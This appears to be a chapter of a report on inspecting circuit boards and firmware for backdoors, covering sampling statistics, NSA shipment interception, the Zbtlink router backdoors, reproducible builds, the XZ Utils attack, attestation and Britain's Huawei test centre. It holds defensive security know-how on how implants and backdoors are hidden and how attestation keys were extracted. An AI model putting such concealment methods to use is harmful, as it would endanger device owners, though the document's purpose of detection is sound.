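After inspectors find that a board differs from the genuine design, they may still need to do a lot of work to learn whether it contains a backdoor. In 2019, an IT company noticed that some of its Cisco network switches had stopped working after a software update, and learned that they were probably counterfeits. It asked the security firm F-Secure to check them for a backdoor. One sign of forgery was on the underside of the board, which very few owners ever see, according to ServeTheHome's *Fake Cisco Switches in the Supply Chain Uncovered*. The boards clearly differed from Cisco's, but forgers have commercial reasons to change a design, so the differences didn't show whether there was a backdoor. According to F-Secure's *The Fake Cisco*, the team needed considerable technical work to conclude, "with a reasonable level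 of confidence", that there was none.

### Electrical measurements and radio sweeps

As with chips, inspectors can compare a board's power use, both idle and working, with that of a known-good board. The 2023 survey describes this method. Normal variation hides small additions here too, since an implant that draws 10 milliwatts adds only 0.003% to the power use of a 300-watt server.

Measuring impedance, which is a circuit's opposition to alternating current, is more sensitive. The inspector sends a weak signal into the board's power wiring, sweeps it through a range of frequencies and records the impedance at each. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) explains that every component contributes to this curve at particular frequencies. A real capacitor, for example, has a little inductance L as well as its capacitance C, and its impedance is lowest at

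f = 1 ÷ (2π√(LC))

With 100 nanofarads of capacitance and 1 nanohenry of inductance, the dip is at about 16 megahertz. If someone adds a part with 10 nanofarads and the same inductance, a new dip can appear near 50 megahertz. But capacitors of the same type commonly differ by 10%, which moves a dip by about 5%, so a small implant among hundreds of capacitors may be hidden by this variation. The method also needs a known-good board to supply the reference curve. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) examines whether a simulated curve could replace it. The inspector would then have to trust the design files instead.

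To look for an undocumented radio, the inspector runs the device in a room whose metal walls block outside signals, and sweeps a receiver across the bands that radios commonly use. If the documents list only Wi-Fi, a transmission in a mobile-phone band needs explaining. The sweep misses a radio that doesn't transmit during the test. A cellular modem normally listens for a base station before it transmits, so the inspector has to supply a test base station there to get a response. A radio that waits for a certain date or a coded signal won't respond even then, but the inspector may still find its chip and antenna in the photographs.

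*SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) criticizes this whole line of research. Papers proposing new measurements often cite Bloomberg's disputed report of spy chips on Supermicro servers as their motivation, but rarely discuss implementation errors or the product's security architecture. If a maker has left a maintenance port open, an attacker can use it without soldering anything to the board.

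### Custody records, seals and certificates

A custody record lists who held a shipment, when they held it, and who signed to take responsibility for it at each handover. It can reveal an unexplained gap, such as two days missing between an airport and a warehouse. It doesn't show that nobody opened the box between handovers, and a dishonest carrier can write a false record that has no gaps.

Tamper-evident packaging helps a buyer detect whether someone has opened a package in transit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) defines tamper-evident measures as those that let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but don't prevent it. Tamper-resistant measures instead make the attack too expensive for some attackers. A numbered sticker is weak evidence because an attacker can print another. A seal with a random pattern, such as glitter set in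 varnish, is much harder to copy. The factory photographs the pattern and sends the picture to the buyer by a separate route, because an attacker who could replace both the seal and the picture would go unnoticed. An intact seal indicates that nobody opened the package after the factory closed it, but it can't verify what was put inside.

To create a signed component certificate, the maker lists the serial numbers of a machine's main parts at the factory and adds a digital signature that nobody can forge without the maker's secret key. On delivery, the buyer's software reads the serial numbers that the parts report and compares them with the list. A match is good evidence that nobody has swapped a listed part for an ordinary replacement. But the comparison won't reveal an implant that doesn't identify itself or a fake part that reports a copied number. The certificate also doesn't cover changes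 to the firmware. To check for those, buyers need attestation, in which the device provides a signed statement of which code it has loaded.

A device's checks on its own parts are even weaker if someone other than the stated manufacturer built it. F-Secure's *Hunting for backdoors in counterfeit Cisco devices* (2020) reports that the forgers designed the switches to bypass component authentication.

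### How many units to inspect

Opening and X-raying every unit of a large order is expensive, and examining the chips usually destroys them, so buyers inspect a sample. If a fraction p of all units is altered and the inspector picks n at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered unit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of units are altered, a random sample of 299 has a just over 95% chance of including at least one altered unit (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹). If only one unit in 10,000 is altered, a random sample of 100 units destroyed for inspection has about a 1% chance of including one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰).

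| Share of units altered | Chance with 30 samples | Chance with 100 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 29,956 |

For large orders, the last column is close to 3 ÷ p. In a smaller order of 1,000 units with ten altered, 258 samples are enough, because each clean unit the inspector removes makes the altered ones a larger share of the rest.

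All these figures assume that the inspection identifies every altered unit it examines. If it catches only half of them, as the 2023 microscope trial did with cell swaps at 28 nanometres, the buyer needs 598 samples instead of 299. A cheap check on every unit can be more likely to find an alteration than a thorough check on a few. If one unit in a shipment of 10,000 is altered, a perfect inspection of 100 units has a 1% chance of catching it. Photographing all 10,000 has a 50% chance, even if a photograph exposes the change only half the time.

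### Equipment altered for one customer

The formula also assumes that an altered unit is as likely as any other to end up in the sample. But an attacker interested in one customer has no reason to alter anyone else's equipment, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) is known to have worked this way. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA document, describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers on their way to targets, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged the devices and sent them on. Its photographs show people opening a package and a "load station" implanting a beacon.

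One such beacon called back to the NSA after several months. The agency already knew the equipment was going into the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment's internet backbone. It then discovered that the company's mobile network used the same backbone, and began collecting records of who called whom and from where.

Suppose a maker ships 100,000 routers a year and an agency alters ten of them, all bound for one telephone company. An inspector who samples 100 of the 100,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding an altered one. The chance is zero if the samples all come from the factory or from shops, because the altered routers were never there.

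The telephone company has to inspect its own deliveries, and sampling is awkward for small orders. If two of its 20 routers are altered and it opens five at random, it has a 45% chance of opening at least one of the altered ones. It would have to open 16 to raise that chance to 95%. It makes more sense to check all 20 with methods that leave the equipment usable, such as photographs, X-rays and impedance measurements.

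A buyer can also try to keep the attacker from knowing which box to intercept. After the NSA's practice became public in 2014, Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company offered to ship equipment to addresses unconnected with the customer (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*). This could defeat an attacker who selects packages by the address on the label, but not one who can read Cisco's order records or who works inside the factory.

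Some implants change a computer's firmware without physically altering the board. An NSA catalogue describes one called DEITYBOUNCE, which an operator without technical training could install in the start-up firmware from a USB stick during an interception. Photographs and X-rays would not show the change, so a board could match its reference perfectly and still carry the implant.

### The radios reported in solar inverters

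Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current of the grid. Most come from China, and makers can usually reach them remotely for updates and maintenance. On 14 May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that US experts who take apart grid equipment had found communication devices not listed in the product documents inside some Chinese-made inverters. One of the two people said experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Such a radio could let someone bypass the firewalls that utilities install to block direct communication with China, and switch inverters off.

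The two people declined to name the manufacturers or give the number of devices. The Department of Energy said that manufacturers had trouble documenting all their products' functions, and that undisclosed functions might not be malicious. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements". Huawei, the largest supplier of inverters, declined to comment. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, Schneier (2025) called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for details and named sources.

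Days later, news of undocumented components in energy equipment imported into Denmark seemed to support the story. But in June, the trade group Green Power Denmark ruled out a connection because the Danish case did not involve solar equipment.

The Department of Energy then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. It shared its analysis, dated 20 January 2026, with companies in the energy industry but did not publish it. Groom, who saw the analysis for Reuters, reports that it found "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality in inverters examined". Two inverters differed from their documentation, and the department judged both differences non-malicious and unintentional.

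This makes a widespread practice less likely but can't exclude a rare or targeted one. A random sample of 30 inverters would have a 96% chance of including an altered one if one in ten were altered, but only a 26% chance if one in a hundred were. Neither published account explains how the laboratories chose their 30 inverters, or whether these included the models that the unnamed people had in mind. Both accounts concern only inverters, so the claim about radios in batteries has been neither confirmed nor refuted. The original claim about inverters could also be literally true but involve nothing harmful, if the experts found radios that manufacturers installed for an ordinary purpose but didn't document.

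An attacker may not need a hidden radio. In 2026 the security firm Jakkaru found that it could take over small inverters from the Chinese maker AP Systems through their normal internet connection, and shut down many at once. The devices authenticated with keys derived from their serial numbers, which were sequential and easy to guess. Comparing the board with its parts list would not have revealed this flaw. Jakkaru counted about 100,000 vulnerable devices online, and AP Systems has since fixed the flaw, according to pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026).

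Governments have since acted on the risk of ordinary remote access. In April 2026 the European Union announced a ban on public funding for projects with Chinese inverters, according to PV Tech's *US considers ban on Chinese solar inverters*. In July the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made inverters from receiving the authorization they need for sale. The reasons quoted in the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) are dependence on foreign supply and the inverters' remote connectivity, with no mention of undocumented radios. In August the FCC narrowed the rule to inverters that work with the public grid but extended it to wired connections, according to Mondaq's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions On Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*. The new definition also covers inverters with no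 communication device if their design allows someone to add one.

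## Checking firmware: reading the image and matching it to its source

After checking a device's circuit board, an inspector still has to check its firmware. One way is to reverse-engineer the firmware, which requires no help from the maker. If the maker provides the source code, the inspector can instead read the code and then verify that the device runs a binary built from it.

### Taking an image apart

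The inspector first needs the firmware image, a file that holds all of a device's software. Many makers offer images for download. In *Zyxel Router Vulnerability Research*, watchfulip could not open a command line on a router that its internet provider had apparently locked down, so he or she downloaded the nearest version from the maker's website. That version may differ from the one on the device, and a dishonest maker could publish a clean image and ship another. It is safer to copy the device's own memory, through a maintenance port or by clipping wires onto the flash chip that stores the firmware.

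Copying the device's memory also matters because someone may have changed the software after delivery. In November 2026 attackers broke into the cloud service that the Chinese maker GL.iNet runs for managing its routers, and used it to install malware on them. A partner company checked 199 routers and found signs of that attack, an older backdoor, or both on 166, according to Help Net Security's *GL.iNet cloud compromise hits routers and KVMs, older backdoors also found* (2026). Checking the images on GL.iNet's website would not have revealed this malware. One sign of infection was a program using a file in the temporary directory. On many routers this directory exists only in working memory and disappears at a restart, so a copy of the flash chip could miss that sign too.

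Makers often encrypt the images they publish, but the device has to decrypt an image to run it, so the key must be somewhere on the device. Inspectors sometimes find an older, unencrypted release that contains the program for decrypting later ones. Otherwise they can read the flash chip after the device has installed the update. Some processors also keep the flash contents encrypted, with a key inside the processor. Inspectors then have to capture the software from working memory while it runs, or ask the maker for it.

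An image usually contains several parts packed end to end, such as a start-up program, the core of an operating system and a compressed file system. A tool called binwalk searches for the byte patterns that mark the beginning of known formats, and extracts what it finds. If a part matches no known format, the inspector can measure its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i, from 0 to 255. Encrypted data looks random, so its entropy is close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while the entropy of text and machine code is clearly lower. Compressed data is also close to 8 bits per byte, but it normally begins with a recognisable header.

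Next, the inspector lists everything that starts when the device is switched on. On a router that runs Linux, short text scripts start the programs, so the inspector can read this list even if the maker has removed function and variable names from the programs. Many makers build on OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, so the inspector can set aside every file that matches the official release and concentrate on what the maker added. Simpler devices have no operating system and no such list. Their firmware is one program, which the inspector has to follow from the processor's first instruction.

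An inspector reads a suspicious program with a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code. Makers usually strip out the symbols, the names programmers gave to functions and variables, so the decompiler labels functions with placeholders such as FUN_00130550 (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026, *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*). This makes reading much slower, but some clues remain. Text such as a server's address is often still legible, and a program that uses shared libraries has to call their functions by name. The inspector can look for calls that run system commands and trace where each command comes from. A command is suspicious if it comes from a network packet sent by an unknown party.

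Running the software can settle what reading leaves unclear, and it can expose code that decrypts itself only when it starts. An emulator imitates the device's processor on an ordinary computer, but firmware often stops when it can't find the hardware it expects. Imitating that hardware well enough used to take a specialist. The security firm Binarly recently used language models to set up emulated copies of ten firmware releases that Zyxel had issued as fixed for its network switches. Binarly then tried an attacker's tool it had obtained for breaking into the switches. The tool worked on all ten releases because Zyxel had repaired a different flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Patched Zyxel GS1900 switches remained open to in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-107441)* (2026). A program can also detect an emulator and run only its harmless functions there. To avoid this, the inspector can run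 the real device on an isolated network.

Finally, the inspector records the device's network traffic. Encryption hides the contents of a message but not its destination, size or timing, and an inspector who controls the device can often log the data before it is encrypted. The inspector has to judge how long to record, because a program that calls its server every 35 seconds will show up in the recording within a minute, but the NSA's beacon in Syria took several months to call back.

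### The Zbtlink routers

Jacob Baines, chief technology officer of the security firm VulnCheck, used most of these steps to find a backdoor in routers from the Chinese maker Zbtlink, starting from a running device. He bought one of the routers on Alibaba, connected it to an isolated network and listed its processes. Linux shows its own internal tasks, called kernel threads, in square brackets, and many of them are named "kworker". *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up* describes two processes that had that name but no brackets, and that used memory as ordinary programs do. They were ordinary programs with full administrator's rights, and their name made them easy to overlook.

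A script in the firmware started them at every boot. The recorded traffic showed the router trying to reach a fixed server, about every 35 seconds according to the public vulnerability record, VulnCheck's *ENDLESSDOORS* (2026). The program was a modified version of a small remote-control tool posted on GitHub in 2015. It let whoever ran the server take complete control of the router. Because it never checked the server's identity, anyone who could intercept the connection could also take control, which VulnCheck confirmed by taking over its own router.

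Baines then checked the roughly two dozen firmware images on Zbtlink's download page, which covered 20 models, and found the same program in all of them. Once an inspector knows which file to look for, checking another image is quick. VulnCheck published hashes for 21 of the images and for the copy of the program inside each. Only six of those copies are different, and nine images contain the same one. The version numbers, which read as dates, run from September 2020 to 2025, so a single contaminated build is unlikely to explain the findings. Baines estimated that at least 100,000 affected routers may be in use, according to CADE's *Researchers report backdoor in Zbtlink routers affecting thousands of devices*, but nobody knows how many are active.

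TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors* reports that Zbtlink at first said the feature was for maintenance and generally stayed only on sample units. Baines's router could have been a sample, but anyone could get the images from a public download page. On 6 August the company suspended sales of the affected routers and withdrew the firmware while it prepared updates. Vicens, writing for Reuters, quotes its statement that the tool was for use "only upon [customers'] explicit request and authorization" and that nobody had ever used it for unauthorised access. Baines objected that this explained neither the disguised name nor the lack of protection, and later reported finding no way for a customer to request or authorise anything.

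Zbtlink can't know that nobody misused the program, because an outsider could have hijacked the connection without using the company's servers. But DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) found no public evidence of use against customers, and experts disagree about whether the maker intended harm. The vulnerability record classifies the program as embedded malicious code, but VulnCheck wrote that record itself.

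On 27 August VulnCheck published a follow-up on an $88 router it had bought on Amazon from a small New York company, which sold Zbtlink hardware under the name Deep Orange. The researchers had to exploit a flaw in the router's remote-login service to read its memory. The firmware, from 2019, was too old to contain the program they were looking for, but Baines reports in *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* that it contained two other backdoors.

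One of the backdoors waited for connections from the internet, and the router's standard firewall rules included an exception that allowed them. An inspector who lists the firewall rules along with the start-up programs can spot such an exception without decompiling anything. VulnCheck scanned the internet for this backdoor and found 203 devices in 22 countries.

The other backdoor connected to a server and contained the name of a backup server. Its programmer had split that name into six fragments, so a simple text search for internet addresses would miss it. The backup name was unregistered, so VulnCheck registered it. By 21 August, 392 devices had connected to it. Of these, 390 were in China and 363 were the same model. Baines took this as a sign of domestic surveillance. The count omits every device set up to connect to the main server, so it gives little idea of the total.

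Some relabelled Zbtlink hardware appears to be clean. The Canadian company MOFI writes its own firmware for it, and VulnCheck found no backdoor in the MOFI firmware it examined. Buyers therefore can't tell from the brand or the factory whether a router has a backdoor, and have to check its particular firmware image.

These backdoors were fairly easy to find. Zbtlink's backdoor ran all the time as a separate program and called a fixed address without encryption. A careful attacker would instead add a few lines of code to a program that already has reason to use the network, and have them wait for a trigger. The process list and the traffic would then look normal, and the inspector would have to find those lines by reading the code.

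### How much of the reading AI can do

A router's image can contain hundreds of programs, more than a person can read closely. Language-model agents have become much better at this work during 2026. Early in the year, Grabowski and colleagues hid simple backdoors in open-source network programs, removed the symbols and gave the results to agents with free decompilers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. Claude Opus 4.5 found one in a web server within five minutes, by noticing that a library called a function for running system commands. Many of the agents' mistakes were errors of judgement. In another program, for example, Opus 4.6 located the exact lines that executed commands from a network packet, but assumed they belonged to a legitimate feature and moved on.

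Across all the models, 28% of the tests on clean programs produced a false alarm. At that rate, an image with 300 clean programs would produce 84 false alarms. Quesma, the software company behind the test, later reported in *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* that a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. But the test has only 33 tasks, far too few to show that a model's false-alarm rate is under 0.001%, the target Grabowski and colleagues set for practical use.

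Newer models understand binaries far better. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) had experts write 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, so that no model could have seen them in training. They compiled the programs into 262 binaries and set six tasks for each. Under standard conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks on 31.5% of the binaries it was graded on. GPT-6 Astra, running without a spending limit or the usual security safeguards, succeeded on 99.2% when any of four attempts counted. Someone who doesn't know the answer still has to work out which attempt is right, which Spence and colleagues regard as an open problem.

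Some of the programs are games with hidden behaviours that can't be reached in normal play. The agent has to trigger these behaviours, which is close to an inspector's task. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026) shows, in results from August, that GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved five of the six firmware images but none of the games. Even the games are easier than a real inspection in one respect, because the agent knows there is something to find.

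In the same experiments, removing symbols noticeably lowered the agents' scores, while compiler optimisation, a classic obstacle for human analysts, had little effect. Deliberate protection, such as encrypting code until it runs, cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50 tasks out of six. GPT-6 Astra largely kept its score, but each completed task cost 1.5 times as much.

Large programs remain difficult for AI agents to analyse. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human analysts on two small programs. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood the programs about as well as the best humans. These agents fetched large amounts of code and rarely went back to it, so they depended on holding most of the program in memory at once. Of 4,000 real binaries, between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the type of software, were too large for a model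 that can take in a million tokens.

A firmware image is also hard to check because it contains many programs that depend on one another. In *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues let each agent create further agents and delegate files to them. Their system inspected about 2.3 times as many files as earlier ones and raised about 5.6 times as many alerts, though the additional alerts are useful only if enough of them are real.

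### Building the same binary twice

A maker can spare inspectors much of this work by making its builds reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets the same binary, bit for bit. The maker provides the exact version of the source and a record of the compiler, libraries and settings. An inspector sets up the same environment on an independent computer, builds the firmware and computes its hash. If the hash matches that of the image on the device, the two images are binary equivalent, and the inspector can read source code instead of machine code. The British tests of Huawei's network equipment relied on this idea.

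Two builds of the same source often differ unless someone has taken care to make them match. Timestamps are a common cause. Some programs include the date and time they were compiled so they can display it, and many archive formats store the time each file last changed. Developers solve this by giving the build tools a fixed time to use instead of the clock, usually the date of the last change to the source.

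Compilers also write the location of source files into error messages and debugging information, so the same code produces different binaries when compiled in /home/anna/router and /build/router. A longer path can shift everything after it, so that one harmless difference changes thousands of bytes. Building in an agreed directory, or having the compiler substitute a fixed path, prevents this. Builds can also vary with the order in which the disk lists files or parallel tasks finish. Inspectors remove the maker's digital signature before comparing, because only the maker has the key needed to reproduce it.

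A mismatched hash shows that two files differ but not where. Tools such as diffoscope unpack both files and show the differences in readable form. An inspector can quickly dismiss a changed date, but an attacker could hide a malicious change among hundreds of unexplained differences.

Reproducible builds are most useful against tampering between the source and the binary. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders on the company's build server swapped in an altered source file during compilation and removed it afterwards. The company signed the result and sent it out as a routine update, which about 18,000 customers received. The stored source code was clean, so an independent build from it would not have matched the shipped update.

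Firmware can match its source and still contain a backdoor. If the inspectors of the Zbtlink routers had rebuilt the firmware from the maker's files, they would have reproduced the backdoor, although they would also have seen the package that contained it. Firmware also commonly includes ready-made binaries from chip suppliers, for example to run the Wi-Fi radio. The build copies these unchanged, so they always match, even though no one outside the supplier has read their source.

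### Corrupted compilers and release files

Ken Thompson described a deeper problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change, so the attacker adds a second rule that makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both rules into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, the attacker restores the original source. The source code of both programs is now clean, but every new version of the compiler built with the corrupted one inherits the attack. Inspectors who all use that compiler to build the login program will get matching binaries that all contain the backdoor.

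David A. Wheeler published a practical check in 2005, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, and extended it in a 2009 dissertation. It requires another compiler that the attacker is unlikely to have corrupted in the same way. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source s, and the other compiler T. The inspector first confirms that A reproduces itself when it compiles s, and then:

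1. compiles s with T, which gives a new compiler, B;
2. compiles s again with B, which gives C;
3. compares C with A, bit for bit.

B and A usually contain different machine code, because different compilers translated them. But if both faithfully follow s, they must produce identical output from the same input, so C should equal A. If A contains Thompson's attack and T doesn't, B is clean, so C is clean too and differs from A.

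Wheeler applied the check to a small C compiler, and later to the much larger GCC. The small compiler's binaries did not match at first because of ordinary bugs. The check needs a compiler that gives the same output each time, and it can't reveal a backdoor openly written in the source code s. It also assumes that the second compiler, T, is free of the same attack. Developers of the Guix operating system have reduced their reliance on such assumptions by building their software in stages from a 357-byte program that a person can check by hand, although they still have to trust the computer and operating system that run it.

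The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, did not require a corrupted compiler. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on the project for about two years and became a maintainer with the right to publish releases. Many Linux distributions build from a release archive that the maintainer prepares, instead of from the public source repository. The archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a build script that was not in the repository.

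The backdoor itself was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files that nobody could usefully read. The build extracted the hidden code and added it to the compression library only when the altered script was present, and only on certain Linux systems. On some distributions the remote-login server loads that library, and there the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through the server.

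Reproducible builds would not have exposed this, because everyone building from the same archive would have produced the same backdoored library. Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the extra script, but release archives routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone aroused no suspicion. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test system took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. By then it had reached the test versions of several distributions but few systems in regular use. Since then, more distributions have begun building directly from repositories, which excludes scripts added only to the archive but not unreadable test files in the repository.

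### Signed updates and attestation

After an inspector has approved a binary, the buyer needs to know that the device runs only that binary. Most makers sign their updates. The maker computes the hash of an image and signs it with a secret key, and the device uses a matching public key to check the signature before installing anything. This stops an outsider from substituting another image. However, a valid signature shows only that someone with the maker's key signed the image, and the compromised SolarWinds update was validly signed.

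Secure Boot, which checks the software a computer starts, depends on manufacturers handling their keys carefully. In 2024 Binarly found that hundreds of computer models relied on test keys, some labelled "DO NOT TRUST", that a supplier had provided as placeholders for manufacturers to replace. One of the private keys had leaked, and anyone who had it could bypass the check on machines that relied on it.

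Signature checks happen inside the device, so the owner has to take the result on trust. Measured boot keeps a record that others can check. As the device starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next one and passes it to a security chip before running it. The chip has a register that software can't set directly. It can only extend it:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

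The final value depends on every component and on their order. Malicious code that starts late can't undo the entry an earlier stage made for it. The scheme needs a starting point that nobody can change, usually a small program fixed in the processor.

For attestation, the buyer's computer sends the device a random number. The security chip signs this number together with the register values, using a key that never leaves the chip. Including the random number in the signature prevents the device from replaying an old answer. The buyer checks the signature and compares the values with those expected for the approved binary. With a reproducible build, the buyer can compute the expected values from inspected source, which links the code someone read to the code the device loaded.

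Attestation shows which code is loaded, not whether it is harmless. A Zbtlink router with a security chip would have correctly attested that it had loaded the maker's firmware, even though that firmware contained a backdoor. Ordinary measured boot also stops measuring once the system has started. If attackers later run commands through a management service, as they did on GL.iNet's routers, the register still contains the approved values. Other chips on the board, such as a mobile modem, often run firmware that nobody measures.

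The signing key can also leak. In 2023 *faulTPM*, from the Technical University of Berlin, showed that someone with a few hours' access to certain AMD processors could extract the secrets of the built-in security module by disturbing the power supply. In October 2025 *TEE.fail*, from a team led by Georgia Tech and Purdue University, described an attack on the protected areas that recent server processors provide for sensitive software. The team placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its main board and observed the encrypted data passing between them. Because the same data at the same address always encrypted to the same result, the team could recover attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement that a machine is running approved code.

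Both attacks require physical access, and Intel and AMD say they never designed their protection to withstand attacks on the memory connection. The attacks pose little risk to a company that keeps a router in its own locked room, but more to a customer who relies on attestation from a server in someone else's building, because the building's operator can open the machine.

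## Checking network equipment: the British tests of Huawei products

For a decade from 2010, Britain tried source review and binary equivalence on network equipment that its telephone companies had bought from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to manage the risk of having the company's products in critical national networks.

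### How the centre worked

Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the British state decided who could work there and what they examined. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort until they received it, typically for six months. Staff had access to Huawei's source code and could test products in copies of the operators' networks. Each year the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products to test.

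Huawei owns the centre that tests its products, which is an obvious conflict of interest. A review by the UK government's National Security Adviser, *Huawei cyber security review* (2013), led to the creation of an oversight board in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. If they disagreed, GCHQ had the final say, according to the terms of reference in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*.

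The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre, and found no major concerns. These audits did not assess the quality of the testing. The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but it could give Huawei the details later if the flaw was nationally significant, as happened in 2019. That year's audit found that three reports, all on minor issues, had reached Huawei before the other recipients.

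The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. Most of its evaluations covered a single product, while a few examined how an operator had combined several products in its network.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Network evaluations completed | Binary equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | One product built repeatably |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | Four products under test |
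| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Eight builds verified |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | Eight builds met the requirement |

The number of product evaluations fell in 2020 because staff could do their core work only inside the secure building, and the pandemic limited how many could be there.

### Matching the source to the binary

The centre's engineers could read Huawei's source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. In 2011 the centre first tried to demonstrate binary equivalence, meaning that the binaries matched the source code. The attempt failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide all of the code, and finished redelivering it a year later. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the engineers had spent years reviewing incomplete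 source.

The centre required the two binaries to be equivalent, and Huawei had to be able to explain any differences easily. This was less strict than the standard for a reproducible build, which is a bit-for-bit match. By the 2018 report, Huawei and the centre had achieved a repeatable build of one product, a unit at the operator's end of broadband lines. But no British operator could install that version, because it depended on versions of other software that did not fit their networks.

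The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes deeper problems that tests of four products exposed in 2018. Huawei compiled its software on virtual machines (simulated computers) that still contained source code and other leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its compilers could produce different output from the same input. Components with the same version number differed significantly. Huawei had rejected similar findings from the centre in 2016. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the binaries in British networks were built from the source code the centre had examined.

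A year later the centre had verified eight builds, so it could be confident that it had inspected those products. Huawei also promised binary equivalence for official releases of all the products it sold to British carriers from December 2020. But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* calls the work a "bespoke project". Huawei's ordinary build process still did not produce binaries that the centre could match, so each new release would need special effort, and the NCSC had no confidence that Huawei would keep this up. Huawei again provided eight suitable builds in 2020, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021*.

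One product could also need several inspections. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network by radio. Huawei said all five belonged to one global product line, but its patches changed so much of the software that the centre had to analyse a different codebase for each operator. With a single version, one review would have covered all four operators, and the centre could have used the results of inspections in other countries.

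If each of the five versions receives three large patches a year, inspectors have 20 builds of one product to check in the first year, including the original versions. That is almost half the 42 product evaluations the whole centre completed in 2019. The NCSC aimed to evaluate each relevant product once every two years, so an operator could install several patches between inspections.

### What the testers found

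The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and issues to British operators in 2018. Many were serious, including default passwords, weak cryptography, and copying routines that could let an outsider overwrite neighbouring memory. The number rose significantly in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better testing and some particularly badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had become worse.

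From 2018 on, the HCSEC Oversight Board gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could sufficiently manage the risks from Huawei's equipment. Its 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, had concluded that the centre was meeting its obligation to provide assurance that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. The board lowered its rating because the link between source and binary was unproven, an ageing operating system would soon lose its supplier's regular support, and Huawei's software development was poor, not because anyone had found a backdoor.

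The NCSC said in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and blamed a lack of basic engineering competence. That judgement covers only the defects the centre found, so it can't rule out a backdoor that the centre missed. The NCSC also stressed that many different attackers could exploit the defects, whatever their origin, although in 2020 it knew of no case of this happening in Britain.

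Huawei accepted the criticism of its software development and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve it. By 2020, the board had seen no credible plan for this. In its 2021 report, the board credited Huawei with fixing all the vulnerabilities the centre had reported during the year, but saw no overall improvement in quality.

### Telling a planted flaw from a careless one

A deliberate flaw is hard to recognise in software that contains hundreds of accidental ones. Suppose testers find 300 similar overflows in a product and somebody planted one of them. If nothing distinguishes it, each overflow has a 1 in 300 chance of being the planted one. With only two overflows, the chance would be 1 in 2, and the testers could investigate the history of both.

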